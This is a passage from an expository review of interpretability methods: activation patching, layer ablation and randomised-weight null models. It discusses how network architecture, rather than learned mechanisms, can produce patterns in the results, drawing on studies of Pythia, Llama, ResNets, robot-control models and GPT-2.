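Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, used prompts that consist of a context and a request, such as a short story followed by a question about it. They copied the residual stream at the last token of one prompt, the donor, into a run on another prompt with a different story and question. For example, the donor could be a story set in Valencia with a question about the city, and the receiving prompt could be a story about Bob in Paris with a question about the main character. The model would answer "Bob" if the patch had no effect and "Valencia" if it overrode everything. But the model might also apply the donor's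 question to the receiving prompt's story and answer "Paris", which is the right answer to neither prompt.

In the language model Pythia-2.8b, all three outcomes occurred, depending on the layer patched. Up to layer 13, the model gave the receiving prompt's own answer. At layers 15 and 16, it gave the composed answer as accurately as it normally answers such questions. From layer 27 on, it gave the donor's answer.

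Variengien and Winsor use three limit layers to describe each model's behaviour on a task. L1 is the last layer at which the receiving prompt's answer keeps more than 80% of the probability the model normally gives to correct answers. L2 is the layer at which the composed answer is most probable. L3 is the first layer at which the donor's answer exceeds the 80% threshold. For Pythia-2.8b on this task, L1, L2 and L3 were layers 13, 16 and 27.

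The fixed ends of the network guarantee the outcomes that define L1 and L3, at least when both prompts end in the same token. Copying that token's vector at the input changes nothing, and copying it after the last layer makes the model give the donor prompt's answer. Where L1 and L3 fall also depends on the threshold, which Variengien and Winsor chose arbitrarily. They point out that a higher threshold would move L1 towards the first layer and L3 towards the last, where the result becomes trivial.

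The architecture permits the composed answer but does not require it. If a network moved the story and the question to the last token at the same layer, patching would not produce a composed answer at any layer. If it moved the story first, a patch in the middle layers would apply the receiving prompt's question to the donor's story. These models consistently deal with the question first, and this order must therefore come from their weights.

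Variengien and Winsor looked for this effect in 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on tasks that included translation, coding and factual recall. In 98 of 106 model-task combinations, the composed answer reached at least 70% of the probability the model normally gave to right answers. The effect also appeared when one prompt had the question before the story and the other had it after, so the copied vector seems to represent the question's meaning and not its position. The main exception was the simple task of completing a repeated pattern, where large models did not show the effect clearly. In Llama 2 70B, L2 lay between layers 39 and 43 for every task, a narrower range than in the other models, and the reason is unclear.

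Variengien and Winsor tested whether mixing two runs puts Pythia-2.8b in an unnatural state by comparing the patched run with an ordinary prompt that combined the same story and question. The direct contributions of the late components were similar, with a relative difference of less than 12%. However, the contributions of individual components varied a great deal from prompt to prompt. For example, one attention head contributed to naming the story's city only if the city was Cusco. The separation between layers can therefore be clean even if the model uses different heads for different prompts.

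Variengien and Winsor also note that copying the last token's vector from prompt A into prompt B gives the same result as copying the vectors at all the other positions from B into A. In both cases, the last vector comes from A and the others from B, so the later layers compute the same output. The recovery from denoising the last token and the share of the effect lost by noising all the other tokens therefore always add up to 100%. Running both experiments repeats the same measurement, so their agreement is not additional evidence.

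*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division within a single calculation. The study asked Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, questions such as which day is two days after Monday. It then copied the last token's vector at layer 15 from this question into one about five days after Thursday. In 81% of cases, the model answered "Saturday", which is two days after Thursday. By layer 15, the number had reached the last token but the weekday had not.

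Copying the vector at the weekday's own token stopped having an effect after layers 15 to 17. From about layer 18, copying the vector at the last token transferred the donor's complete answer. The effect had to move to the last token at some layer, but the model could have moved it at any depth and could have moved the weekday first. The composed answer shows that the model uses the number stored at the last token to work out the day, rather than fetching a finished answer from an earlier token.

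Patching whole vectors could not show which component does the addition, so Feucht and colleagues trained a search for parts of the vector that held the weekday, the number or the answer. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could replace the weekday and the number separately. Just after it, they could no longer do that, but they could replace the answer. This suggests that the model combines the weekday and the number in that feed-forward part, though a trained search can produce effects of its own.

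### The level of the curve and its increase

The level of the last token's recovery curve at a given layer measures how much of the effect that token's vector can restore after that layer. The increase from the previous layer measures how much the layer itself added. In network A, the level is 100% after layers 2, 3 and 4, but the increase is 100 percentage points at layer 2 and zero at layers 3 and 4.

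If copying the last token recovers nearly 100%, the later layers can produce nearly the full effect without clean information from any other token. The level of recovery is the right measure for this kind of claim, but it is a poor guide to where something happens, because it includes everything that arrived in earlier layers and has to end at 100%. High values in the late layers therefore do not mean that those layers are important.

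Measuring the increase at each layer avoids that mistake, but the architecture fixes the total. Recovery at the last token starts at 0% and ends at 100%, so the increases over all layers must add up to 100 points. In a 32-layer model, the average increase is about 3 points, and at least one layer must reach it. Finding a layer with the largest increase is therefore expected, but the size of that increase might be informative if it is far above what the same architecture produces without the claimed mechanism.

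The increase can also look sharper or more gradual than the process behind it. In Pythia-2.8b, the accuracy of the composed answer jumped from chance to its normal level between layers 14 and 15. Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest logit, so a steady shift in the logits can appear as a sudden jump when one answer overtakes another. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model interpreted the question over several layers at the question's tokens before attention moved the result to the last token.

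Averaging over prompts can make a sharp effect look gradual. When Meng and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each prompt, restoring the last subject token raised the right answer's probability by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 8.7 when they used the best single layer for all prompts. Different prompts peaked at different layers, so the average curve was lower and broader than a typical curve for one prompt. A gradual handover to the last token in an average plot may likewise combine many sharp handovers at different layers.

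A harder problem is that an increase can appear at the wrong layer. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow an instruction about whether to trust the text in its prompt. Given the false statement that the capital of France is London, the model should answer "London" if told to trust the text and "Paris" if told to ignore it. The researchers then looked for the layers that move the instruction and the two possible answers to the last token.

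In one experiment, both prompts told the model to ignore the context, but the donor prompt asked for the capital of France and the receiving prompt for the capital of Italy. Copying the residual stream at the last token suggested that the answer arrived mainly after layer 18 and was complete after layer 24. When Minder and colleagues copied only the outputs of attention layers, the answer mostly arrived between layers 13 and 18. Layer 24 instead suppressed the donor's answer in the patched run.

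A patch at layer 18 supplies the donor's answer, but the remaining attention layers still draw on the receiving prompt's earlier tokens, and at layer 24 they suppress that answer. A patch after layer 24 avoids this suppression, so part of the late increase at that layer does not reflect new information.

The same limitation affected the instruction itself. The residual stream curve showed that the model's choice had switched by about layer 16, but not that attention in layers 13 to 16 was bringing the instruction in. Minder and colleagues conclude that this kind of patching can only indicate the latest layer at which the intervention works, and cannot identify the attention layers responsible or later suppression.

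Their alternative also has a fixed result if it copies the outputs of all the attention layers at the last token. When both prompts end in the same token, differences between them can reach the last position only through attention, so these outputs form a complete cut and copying them all must reproduce the donor's answer. How few layers are enough depends on what the model has learned. In the experiment with the two capitals, seven were enough, but Minder and colleagues also found that several different sets of layers can have the same effect, so a set that works is not necessarily the one the model normally relies on.

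## How layer design shapes the results of layer ablation

How layers are connected affects ablation curves as well as patching curves. The damage from removing a layer depends largely on whether information can bypass it.

### Removing a layer with and without a bypass

A residual network adds the output of each block (a short group of layers) to the block's input, just as a transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream. In a plain chain, each layer passes on only its own output. Write y₀ for the input, f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the calculations of three successive blocks or layers, and y₁, y₂ and y₃ for the states after them. The final states are then:

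residual network: y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₂)

plain chain: y₃ = f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀)))

Now suppose a researcher sets the output of f₂ to zero:

residual network: y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₃(y₁)

plain chain: y₃ = f₃(0)

With the second block deleted, the plain chain gives the same output for every input, whatever its weights, because the only path from input to output ran through that block. In the residual network, the running sum y₁ is unaffected, and the third block receives it instead of y₂. The final state changes by f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₂) − f₃(y₁), which is the deleted block's own contribution plus its effect on the third block's output.

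The bypass guarantees that the earlier sum gets through, but deleting a block could still ruin the result. This would happen if the weights made the deleted block's output, f₂(y₁), larger than everything else in the sum.

A researcher can also remove a layer from a plain chain by connecting its neighbours directly, which gives y₃ = f₃(f₁(y₀)). Information about the input still reaches the output, so the wiring no longer guarantees failure, but f₃ now receives a kind of input it never received in training. In a residual network, zeroing a block is the same as connecting its neighbours directly.

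### Deleting layers from VGG and ResNet

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared the two designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Their plain chain was a 15-layer version of VGG, a standard image classifier, and their residual network, or ResNet, had 110 layers in 54 blocks. They deleted one layer or block at a time from the trained networks and connected its neighbours, without retraining.

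Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block of the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference, but deleting one of the few blocks that downsample (reduce the height and width of the image) did modest damage. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, showed the same pattern, though deleting a downsampling block did somewhat more damage.

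Veit and colleagues explain the difference by counting routes. Information can go through each block or around it, so a network with *n* blocks has 2ⁿ routes from input to output. Deleting a block leaves half of them, whereas deleting a layer from a plain chain breaks its only route. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks left about a thousandth of the routes, but the error rate was still only about 20%, while deleting twenty did severe damage.

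The number of routes cannot explain the peaks, because deleting any block halves it. The peaks may instead come from the wiring. At most blocks the bypass carries an exact copy of the input, but a downsampling block changes the shape of the state, so its bypass must alter the state too. This difference does not guarantee a peak. Veit and colleagues left the altered bypass in place and found that skipping random blocks during training reduced the network's dependence on downsampling blocks.

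VGG fails when a layer is deleted partly because its later layers have learned to work with that layer's output. Information could still get through, because Veit and colleagues connected the deleted layer's neighbours. The VGG and ResNet tests also differ in more than the skip connections, since each deletion removed one of 15 layers from this VGG but one of 54 blocks from the ResNet.

### Resetting layers to random weights

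Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, kept every layer in place and replaced its trained weights with either its initial random values or new random values drawn from the same distribution. This leaves every path through the network intact but scrambles what passes through the layer.

In a small network that classified handwritten digits and whose layers formed a single chain, resetting a layer to its initial weights ruined accuracy only for the first layer, whereas giving it new random weights ruined accuracy for any layer. Both tests used the same architecture, so it can't explain the difference. The other layers may still have been able to use a reset layer's output because they had trained alongside a layer that began with those weights. In VGG, too, the early layers were sensitive to being reset to their initial weights, but the late ones were not. So even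 when a network has only one path, not every layer is critical when reset to its initial weights.

In ResNets, the critical blocks were spread through the network, mostly at the start of each stage, where the image shrinks. The next table gives error rates for the remaining blocks, whose bypass carries an exact copy of the block's input. The last column gives error rates for networks that Zhang and colleagues trained without any of these remaining blocks.

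| Task and network | Full network | One block reset (average) | Trained without these blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.23% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.74% | 38.54% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.74% | 32.42% | 41.50% |

The bypass helps explain why a single reset has so little effect here, and why the blocks at the start of each stage are critical. In those blocks, the bypass has its own weights, so resetting the whole block scrambles both routes and no intact copy of the earlier state gets through.

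The effect of resetting a block also depends on the task. In smaller ResNets, many blocks with an exact bypass tolerated a reset on CIFAR-10 but were sensitive to it on ImageNet. The bypass is the same in both cases, so the difference must come largely from what the networks had to learn.

A low ablation curve also doesn't mean that the layers are useless. Resetting one block of the ImageNet ResNet-152 raised its error by 0.7 percentage points on average, but training the network without any of these blocks raised it by almost ten. Zhang and colleagues also found that resetting all the tolerant blocks of a deep ResNet at once ruined its performance, though it could withstand resetting about half of them if they were well chosen, such as every other block.

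Zhang and colleagues suggest that one can usually tell from the architecture alone which layers will tolerate a reset. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) tested how far such patterns depend on training. They compared fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on the same images with different methods. They reset one layer at a time to new random weights and measured how far the output probabilities moved, on a scale from 0 to 100%.

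Three layers were critical in all fifty networks: the first layer, the final classification layer, and the layer on the bypass at the start of the first stage. The first and final layers have no bypass, so everything must pass through them. At the later stages, the importance of the bypass layer varied with the training method.

No layer was dispensable in every network. Ablating one layer in the third stage had an average effect of 36%, but the effect was 95% in a network trained with PixMix, which alters the training images. Training on images designed to mislead the network made layers in the first two stages more important, while several methods that learn without labels left many dispensable layers in the last three stages. The architecture therefore explains the few layers whose effects are consistent across networks, and training strongly influences the effects of the rest.

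### Robot models: zeroing the whole stream or one addition

A more recent comparison shows how easily two different operations can be mistaken for the same ablation. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They zeroed one layer at a time and measured how often the robot completed its task in simulation. The table gives success rates for two of these models on four groups of tasks. For SmolVLA, the rates after zeroing are averages over the layers of its action expert, the part that generates movements.

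| Model | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, intact | 98.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| X-VLA, any one layer zeroed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, intact | 74.8% | 87.6% | 65.6% | 41.2% |
| SmolVLA, one layer zeroed | 71.0% | 76.5% | 61.8% | 19.2% |

Zeroing any one of the 16 layers in the action-generating part of a third model, GR00T N1.5, also reduced its success rate to 0% on the three groups of tasks tested. SmolVLA therefore looks far more robust than the other two models.

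An appendix to the paper shows that the operations were different. In X-VLA and GR00T, Grant and colleagues zeroed the full output of the layer, which is the whole residual stream, including everything the earlier layers had added. SmolVLA's code runs the parts of each layer separately, so they zeroed only the output of its feed-forward part. Written as before, with *a* for the layer's attention output:

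X-VLA and GR00T: state after the layer = 0

SmolVLA: state after the layer = state before the layer + *a*

Zeroing the residual stream in X-VLA is like zeroing a layer in a network without skip connections. If the images and the instruction enter X-VLA's action-generating transformer only at the start, all information about them passes through the stream, so zeroing it at any layer stops them from affecting the robot's movements. In that case, the robot was certain to fail at any task it cannot do without them, whichever layer was zeroed.

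GR00T is a less clear case because every second layer in its action-generating part reads from the images and instruction again. The layers after the zeroed one could therefore recover some of this information, but the stream they work with would have lost everything else.

Grant and colleagues describe the X-VLA and GR00T results as upper bounds on each layer's importance. The table cannot show which model is more robust, because the two models underwent different operations. X-VLA tolerates smaller changes. When the researchers removed only features associated with a particular concept from its stream, success fell by an average of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the group of tasks.

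Comparisons between layers within SmolVLA are more informative because the ablation was the same each time. On the long tasks, success ranged from 0% to 33% depending on which layer's feed-forward part was ablated, so at least one of these parts was indispensable.

### The dispute over grouped-query attention

The robot study compared models using different operations. A dispute about language models concerns comparisons between families that differ in many other ways.

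An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from the positions it can attend to. The result determines how much of each position's value the head takes. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that this sharing concentrates circuits in fewer heads. The study compared Pythia, a family of language models with standard attention, with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. Venkatesh ablated the most important heads one after another and counted how many it took to remove 80% of a model's performance:

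| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts known to all tested models in the family | 50 | 1 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 22 | 6 |
| Naming the recipient, as in the John and Mary sentence | 2 | 1 |

Part of this gap may come from how the heads are counted. Qwen2.5-1.5B has twelve query heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values, so removing one set disrupts the six heads that share it. If each ablation in Qwen removed a shared set, the comparison for factual recall would be six heads against 50, still a large gap. But for repeated sequences, six ablations could disrupt up to 36 heads, more than the 22 in Pythia.

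The test conditions differed too. Pythia received sentences to complete, whereas Qwen received questions to answer. The facts also differed, because Venkatesh tested each family on the facts that all three of its models knew, 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen. The choice of facts can greatly change the result, as Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations on its family's shared facts but only four on all the facts it knew itself.

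Grouped-query attention alone also does not produce the bottleneck Venkatesh found in the first layer of the larger Qwen models. Ablating all the attention heads in that layer reduced factual recall by 97% in the 1.5B-parameter model and 93% in the 7B model, but by only 36% in the 0.5B model, which also uses grouped-query attention. In the two larger models, the most important head for naming the recipient was also in the first layer. Later layers may depend on this layer for many tasks, in which case the drop in recall would not identify a circuit for recalling facts.

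In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied the causal tracing method of Meng and colleagues to 17 models. At the last token of the subject, restoring early feed-forward outputs had the largest effects in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, while early attention outputs stood out in Qwen2.5-1.5B. LLaMA and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, so attention type alone can't explain this difference. Feed-forward layer size, number of heads, tokenizer type and vocabulary size couldn't explain it either.

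Choe and colleagues also measured how unevenly the effects were spread across the layers. Qwen's attention effects were concentrated in one early layer, while LLaMA's were distributed more evenly, like those in GPT-2 XL, which has standard attention.

This does not refute Venkatesh's claim, because Choe and colleagues compared layers and did not count heads. Grouped-query attention might also concentrate circuits only when combined with another feature of Qwen. The apparent location of recall also depended partly on the test. Replacing the output of Qwen's most concentrated attention layer with its corrupted version reduced the restored effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding feed-forward layer. But attention appeared important again when the researchers zeroed its output in five neighbouring layers.

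Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that a controlled experiment would need matched models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that further training GPT-2 and OLMo towards sparser attention reduced the number of heads needed to explain 90% of a prediction by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5. That is much less than 50 to 1, but it means that a difference in circuit concentration can come from training alone.

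Matched models are feasible. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) trained 500-million-parameter models with each type of attention on the same 15 billion tokens and matched their parameter counts exactly. The two types gave consistent results on ordinary language tasks. The study did not compare their circuits, but counting heads in such a pair would test Venkatesh's claim much better than comparing Pythia with Qwen.

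### Patterns that are both learned and architectural

An untrained Qwen model can't recall facts, so it has no recall circuit until training creates one. If Venkatesh is right, that circuit ends up in a few heads because Qwen's design makes heads share keys and values. The concentration would then be both learned and architectural.

Patterns of this kind form a middle category between those that the wiring guarantees and those that depend on the particular training. The table shows how one could tell them apart:

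| Origin of the pattern | Same wiring, random weights | Same wiring, different training | Relevant design choice changed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring alone | Present | Present | Can disappear |
| Training, because of the wiring | Absent | Usually present | Changes |
| Particular training method or data | Absent | Changes | Usually present |

The 100% recovery at a complete cut is due to the architecture alone. The ResNet-50 layer that became critical with PixMix shows the influence of that training method.

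The middle category is easy to mistake for evidence of a mechanism specific to the task. The pattern is absent when a researcher randomises the whole network, so it is learned. Retraining the same design from different initial weights would not reveal the mistake, because the wiring stays the same. A network with a different design might perform the task equally well without the pattern.

The effects of weights and architecture can be hard to separate even within one network. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, studied TRM, a small puzzle-solving model that repeatedly updates two internal states using the same weights for both. They added noise to one maze cell in one of the states and measured how much of the resulting change stayed in neighbouring cells. The share was 58% for one state and 3% for the other, close to the 2.6% expected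 by chance. Because the weights are shared, the difference must come from what each update receives and when it runs, although training had fitted the weights to both uses.

### Retraining with one design choice changed

To identify a pattern in the middle category, a researcher has to change one design choice, train the network again and repeat the ablation. Li, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Mix-LN*, did this for the position of normalization, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size. If *x* is the residual stream, *F* the attention or feed-forward part and *N* the normalization, the two common designs are:

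Pre-LN: new stream = *x* + *F*(*N*(*x*))

Post-LN: new stream = *N*(*x* + *F*(*x*))

Pre-LN normalizes only the input to each sublayer, so the residual connection carries the stream forward unchanged. Post-LN normalizes the stream after every addition. Both designs have the same complete cuts, and copying the whole stream at any layer would recover 100% in either.

Li and colleagues first compared LLaMA2-7B, a Pre-LN model, with BERT-large, a Post-LN model. Removing late layers did little damage to LLaMA2, while removing early layers did little damage to BERT. But the models also differ in training data and much else, and the researchers tested them on different tasks. So they trained two 130-million-parameter LLaMA models that differed only in the position of the normalization. They removed one layer at a time and measured accuracy on a set of easy science questions.

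In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any layer after the first had a negligible effect. In the Post-LN model, removing any of the first eight layers had little effect, but the last three were essential. The two models were almost equally good at predicting text, with perplexities of 26.78 for Pre-LN and 26.95 for Post-LN (lower is better), so the difference does not simply reflect a failure to train one of them.

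Li and colleagues explain this through gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights. In a Pre-LN model, nothing rescales the residual stream, so it tends to grow as layers add to it. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the stream has a length of about 2 after four layers and about 5 after 25, so each new addition changes it proportionally less. Late layers pass on their input nearly unchanged, and their gradients are small.

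In a Post-LN model, the gradient has to pass back through every normalization on its way to the early layers. Each one divides it by roughly the standard deviation σ of the vector being normalized, so after *L* normalizations the factor is:

1/σ₁ × 1/σ₂ × … × 1/σ_L

If every σ were 1.5, twelve normalizations would leave less than 1% of the gradient, and the early layers would learn little. Li and colleagues measured the gradients at the start of training and found the expected imbalance in both models. The architecture therefore gave some layers larger gradients before the models had learned anything, and training plausibly turned this into a difference in importance.

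Gradients may be only part of the explanation. A late layer's addition to an already large stream has less effect on the model's output, however well the layer has trained. Comparing how much each layer changes the stream before and after training would help separate these effects.

Li and colleagues call Pre-LN "the root cause" of ineffective deep layers in language models. Their experiment strongly supports a causal role for normalization in small models, but it compares only one model of each type. They could not repeat it at larger sizes because Post-LN training failed. At 250 million parameters, the Post-LN model had a perplexity of 1,409, compared with 21.92 for Pre-LN. Gavrikov and colleagues found that training can also change how much an image classifier uses its late layers, even when its design stays the same.

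Results from a hybrid design further support the role of normalization. Li and colleagues used Post-LN in the first quarter of the layers and Pre-LN in the rest, which should strengthen the gradients in the deeper layers. This improved perplexity at every model size they tested, from 26.78 to 26.07 at 130 million parameters and from 18.65 to 18.18 at one billion.

An earlier paper, *Accelerating Training of Transformer-Based Language Models with Progressive Layer Dropping* (2020), compared the two designs by randomly dropping half the layers during training. Performance fell significantly with Post-LN but only modestly with Pre-LN. This suggests that overall tolerance to missing layers depends on where the normalization is placed, but it doesn't show which layers mattered most.

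Zhang and colleagues instead varied the width of the layers in their plain chains for handwritten digits. When the layers were wider, restoring the starting weights of those after the first harmed performance less. The researchers averaged over five training runs at each width, so chance differences between runs are a less likely explanation. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, so how much width mattered depended on the task.

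This control works only if the original and altered networks have the same training data, similar numbers of parameters and similar final performance. Even then, changing one design choice can make the old training settings unsuitable, as the failed Post-LN models show. Researchers can tune the settings separately for each design, but then the networks differ in their training settings as well as their design. If a pattern appears in both networks, it does not depend on the design choice that was changed, though it may depend on another that they share.

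## Comparing the trained network with randomised copies

Retraining a network to test a single design choice takes a lot of compute. A test that takes less compute keeps the architecture, replaces the trained weights with random ones and repeats the analysis. If the same spike appears, training was not needed to produce it. The network with random weights is a null model, a system that lacks the claimed mechanism, so its results show what the method produces without that mechanism.

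### Saliency maps from random networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used this test on a different method, saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that an image classifier appears to rely on. They randomised the weights of trained classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, until no trained weights were left. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others alone. In both versions, they compared the new maps with the originals.

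Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel, changed substantially.

Two other methods passed or failed the test depending on which feature of the map one compared. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but it came from the image, which both methods roughly multiply by the gradient. The signs of the values, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the class, stopped matching almost as soon as the top layers were random.

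Architecture can also produce a convincing saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across the image. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filter outputs are above zero. This pattern is constant across uniform areas but changes at edges, so the map outlines objects even if the filter is random.

The test's outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained one network to recognise a digit and another to recognise a shape in the same pictures, which contained more than one object. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network.

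The choice of prompts matters in a similar way for patching. If two prompts differ in one token, the fixed ends of the heat map will match in trained and random networks.

### An untrained GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues ran the comparison in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), an early study of patching in language models that examined gender stereotypes in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "she" a higher probability than "he", and replacing "nurse" with "man" reverses this. They divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype (here "he") by the probability of the one that fits it ("she"). Their total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, or T divided by the ratio for the original sentence. Here the ratio rises from 0.14 to 13.1, a total effect of about 93.

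They also measured the total effect in a GPT-2 Small with random weights:

| Test set | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Professions (short sentences like the one above) | 112.28 | 0.12 |
| Winobias (a pronoun that could refer to either of two people) | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Winogender (similar to Winobias) | 0.10 | 0.05 |

On the first test set, the effect is more than 900 times as large in the trained network as in the randomised copies, which is strong evidence that the bias came from training. On Winogender it is only twice as large. Vig and colleagues generally report results for Winobias and Winogender after removing sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. Any network will have a positive average after this filter, even if its effects are noise. Without the filter, the trained network's effects fall to 0.115 on Winobias and 0.02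 on Winogender.

Vig and colleagues then changed the attention of one head at a time to find where the effect occurred. In the trained model, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger effects than the rest, and changing ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The effects were not concentrated this way in the random network. This is good evidence that training produced the pattern, though one random network cannot show how much such networks vary.

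Vig and colleagues also patched individual neurons (single numbers in the state) at the profession word. The effects were largest in the token vectors and the first layer. They can decline from there without training, because the profession word is the changed token. The learned part of the curve is a small second rise in the middle layers, which appeared in every trained GPT-2 model but not in the random one. Vig and colleagues also note that patching all the neurons together gives the total effect by definition, an early statement of the complete-cut identity.

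### A p-value from many random copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing the trained network with many randomised copies. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability methods, including those that fit a map between a network's states and a proposed algorithm, have produced similar false findings in random networks.

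To run the test, a researcher first chooses a statistic that measures how strong the finding is, and calculates it for the trained network. The researcher then creates *B* copies with randomised weights, repeats the whole analysis on each and counts the copies whose statistic is at least as large:

p = (1 + number of copies at least as extreme) / (*B* + 1)

If three of 99 copies equal or exceed the trained network, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. The 1 is added to count the trained network as one of the draws. If the trained network were just another random draw, a p-value this low would occur at most 4% of the time. The smallest possible p-value is 0.01 with 99 copies and about 0.048 with 20. With fewer than 19 copies, p cannot reach 0.05.

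Now suppose the statistic is recovery at a complete cut. The identity that Tanyel and Ayvaz proved holds for any weights, so the trained network and all 99 copies have a recovery of exactly 100%. Because every copy ties with the trained network, p is (1 + 99)/100 = 1, and the test correctly gives no evidence that training produced the 100%. The researcher should round the recoveries before comparing them. Otherwise a trained network at 100.0001% would rank above copies at 99.9999%, and p would reflect only rounding errors.

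The result changes completely if the statistic is the patching effect G instead of recovery. At a complete cut, G equals T, which was 8 in the invented example with the two landmarks. An untrained network barely distinguishes "Paris" from "Rome", so T would be close to zero in every copy and p would be 0.01. This would correctly show that training taught the model to give different answers for the two landmarks, but it would not show anything specific to the patched site.

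A heat map also raises the problem of multiple tests seen in the salmon study. With 32 layers and ten tokens there are 320 cells, and about 16 of them would have a p-value of 0.05 or less even if training had changed nothing. One solution is to compare the highest value in the whole map with the highest value in each randomised copy's map. The researcher would have to leave out the first and last columns, because their values are the same in every network.

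The paper states that no dead salmon artefacts can remain if the copies have completely new weights. This claim is too strong, because up to one random network in twenty can still pass the test at a threshold of 0.05.

### What the test changed in three probing studies

The same paper applied the test to probes, simple models that learn to predict a property of a text from a network's internal states. It used 100 randomised copies of the network in each of three experiments.

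In the first, the probes predicted whether a film review was positive or negative from the states of BERT, a language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing. But they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend. A random network evidently preserves enough information about the words in a review for a probe to predict the sentiment.

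In the second experiment, the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers remained significantly better than the random copies. The advantage over the copies was also much smaller than the advantage over always guessing the most common part of speech. According to the paper, this does not show that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already in the token vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

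The third experiment used the language model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained token vectors, and only the layers had random weights. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. That number is so large partly because the random copies differ little from one another, so it does not mean that the trained layers added much geographical knowledge.

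### What to randomise

The copies in the third experiment kept part of what the model had learned, so they tested a narrower claim than fully random copies would. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds of null model and recommends reporting which one a study used, because each answers a different question:

| Null model | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the result depend on training at all? |
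| Layers random, token vectors trained | Do the trained layers add anything to the token vectors? |
| One block random | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| States randomly rotated | Does the result depend on particular directions or neurons? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | When during training did the result appear? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the analysis find such a result in noise? |

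When a researcher randomises one block, a spike may disappear only because the later layers receive unfamiliar input, as in the layer-resetting experiments.

A random rotation turns all the state vectors at a site together, so the distances and angles between them stay the same. A probe that can use any direction would do equally well afterwards. If the researcher reverses the rotation before the next layer, the network's output doesn't change, and the rotation affects only findings about individual neurons. Without the reversal, the next layer receives the same information in directions it has not learned to use.

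Even fully random weights can differ from trained ones in ways that have little to do with any mechanism. For example, training changes how large the weights are and how strongly a layer amplifies different directions. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) isolates such differences in image classifiers by giving random weights a single property of the trained ones, then measuring how well a probe can recover each layer's input. Each property tested shifted the result in a consistent direction across models. A trained network can therefore differ from its random copies because of a general property of its weights, even if it has no mechanism for the task.

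### When the untrained network cannot do the task

Probes can be used on random networks because the probe itself learns to produce the answer. Patching, however, measures the network's own output. An untrained network cannot do the task, so T is usually close to zero and recovery, which divides by T, becomes unstable.

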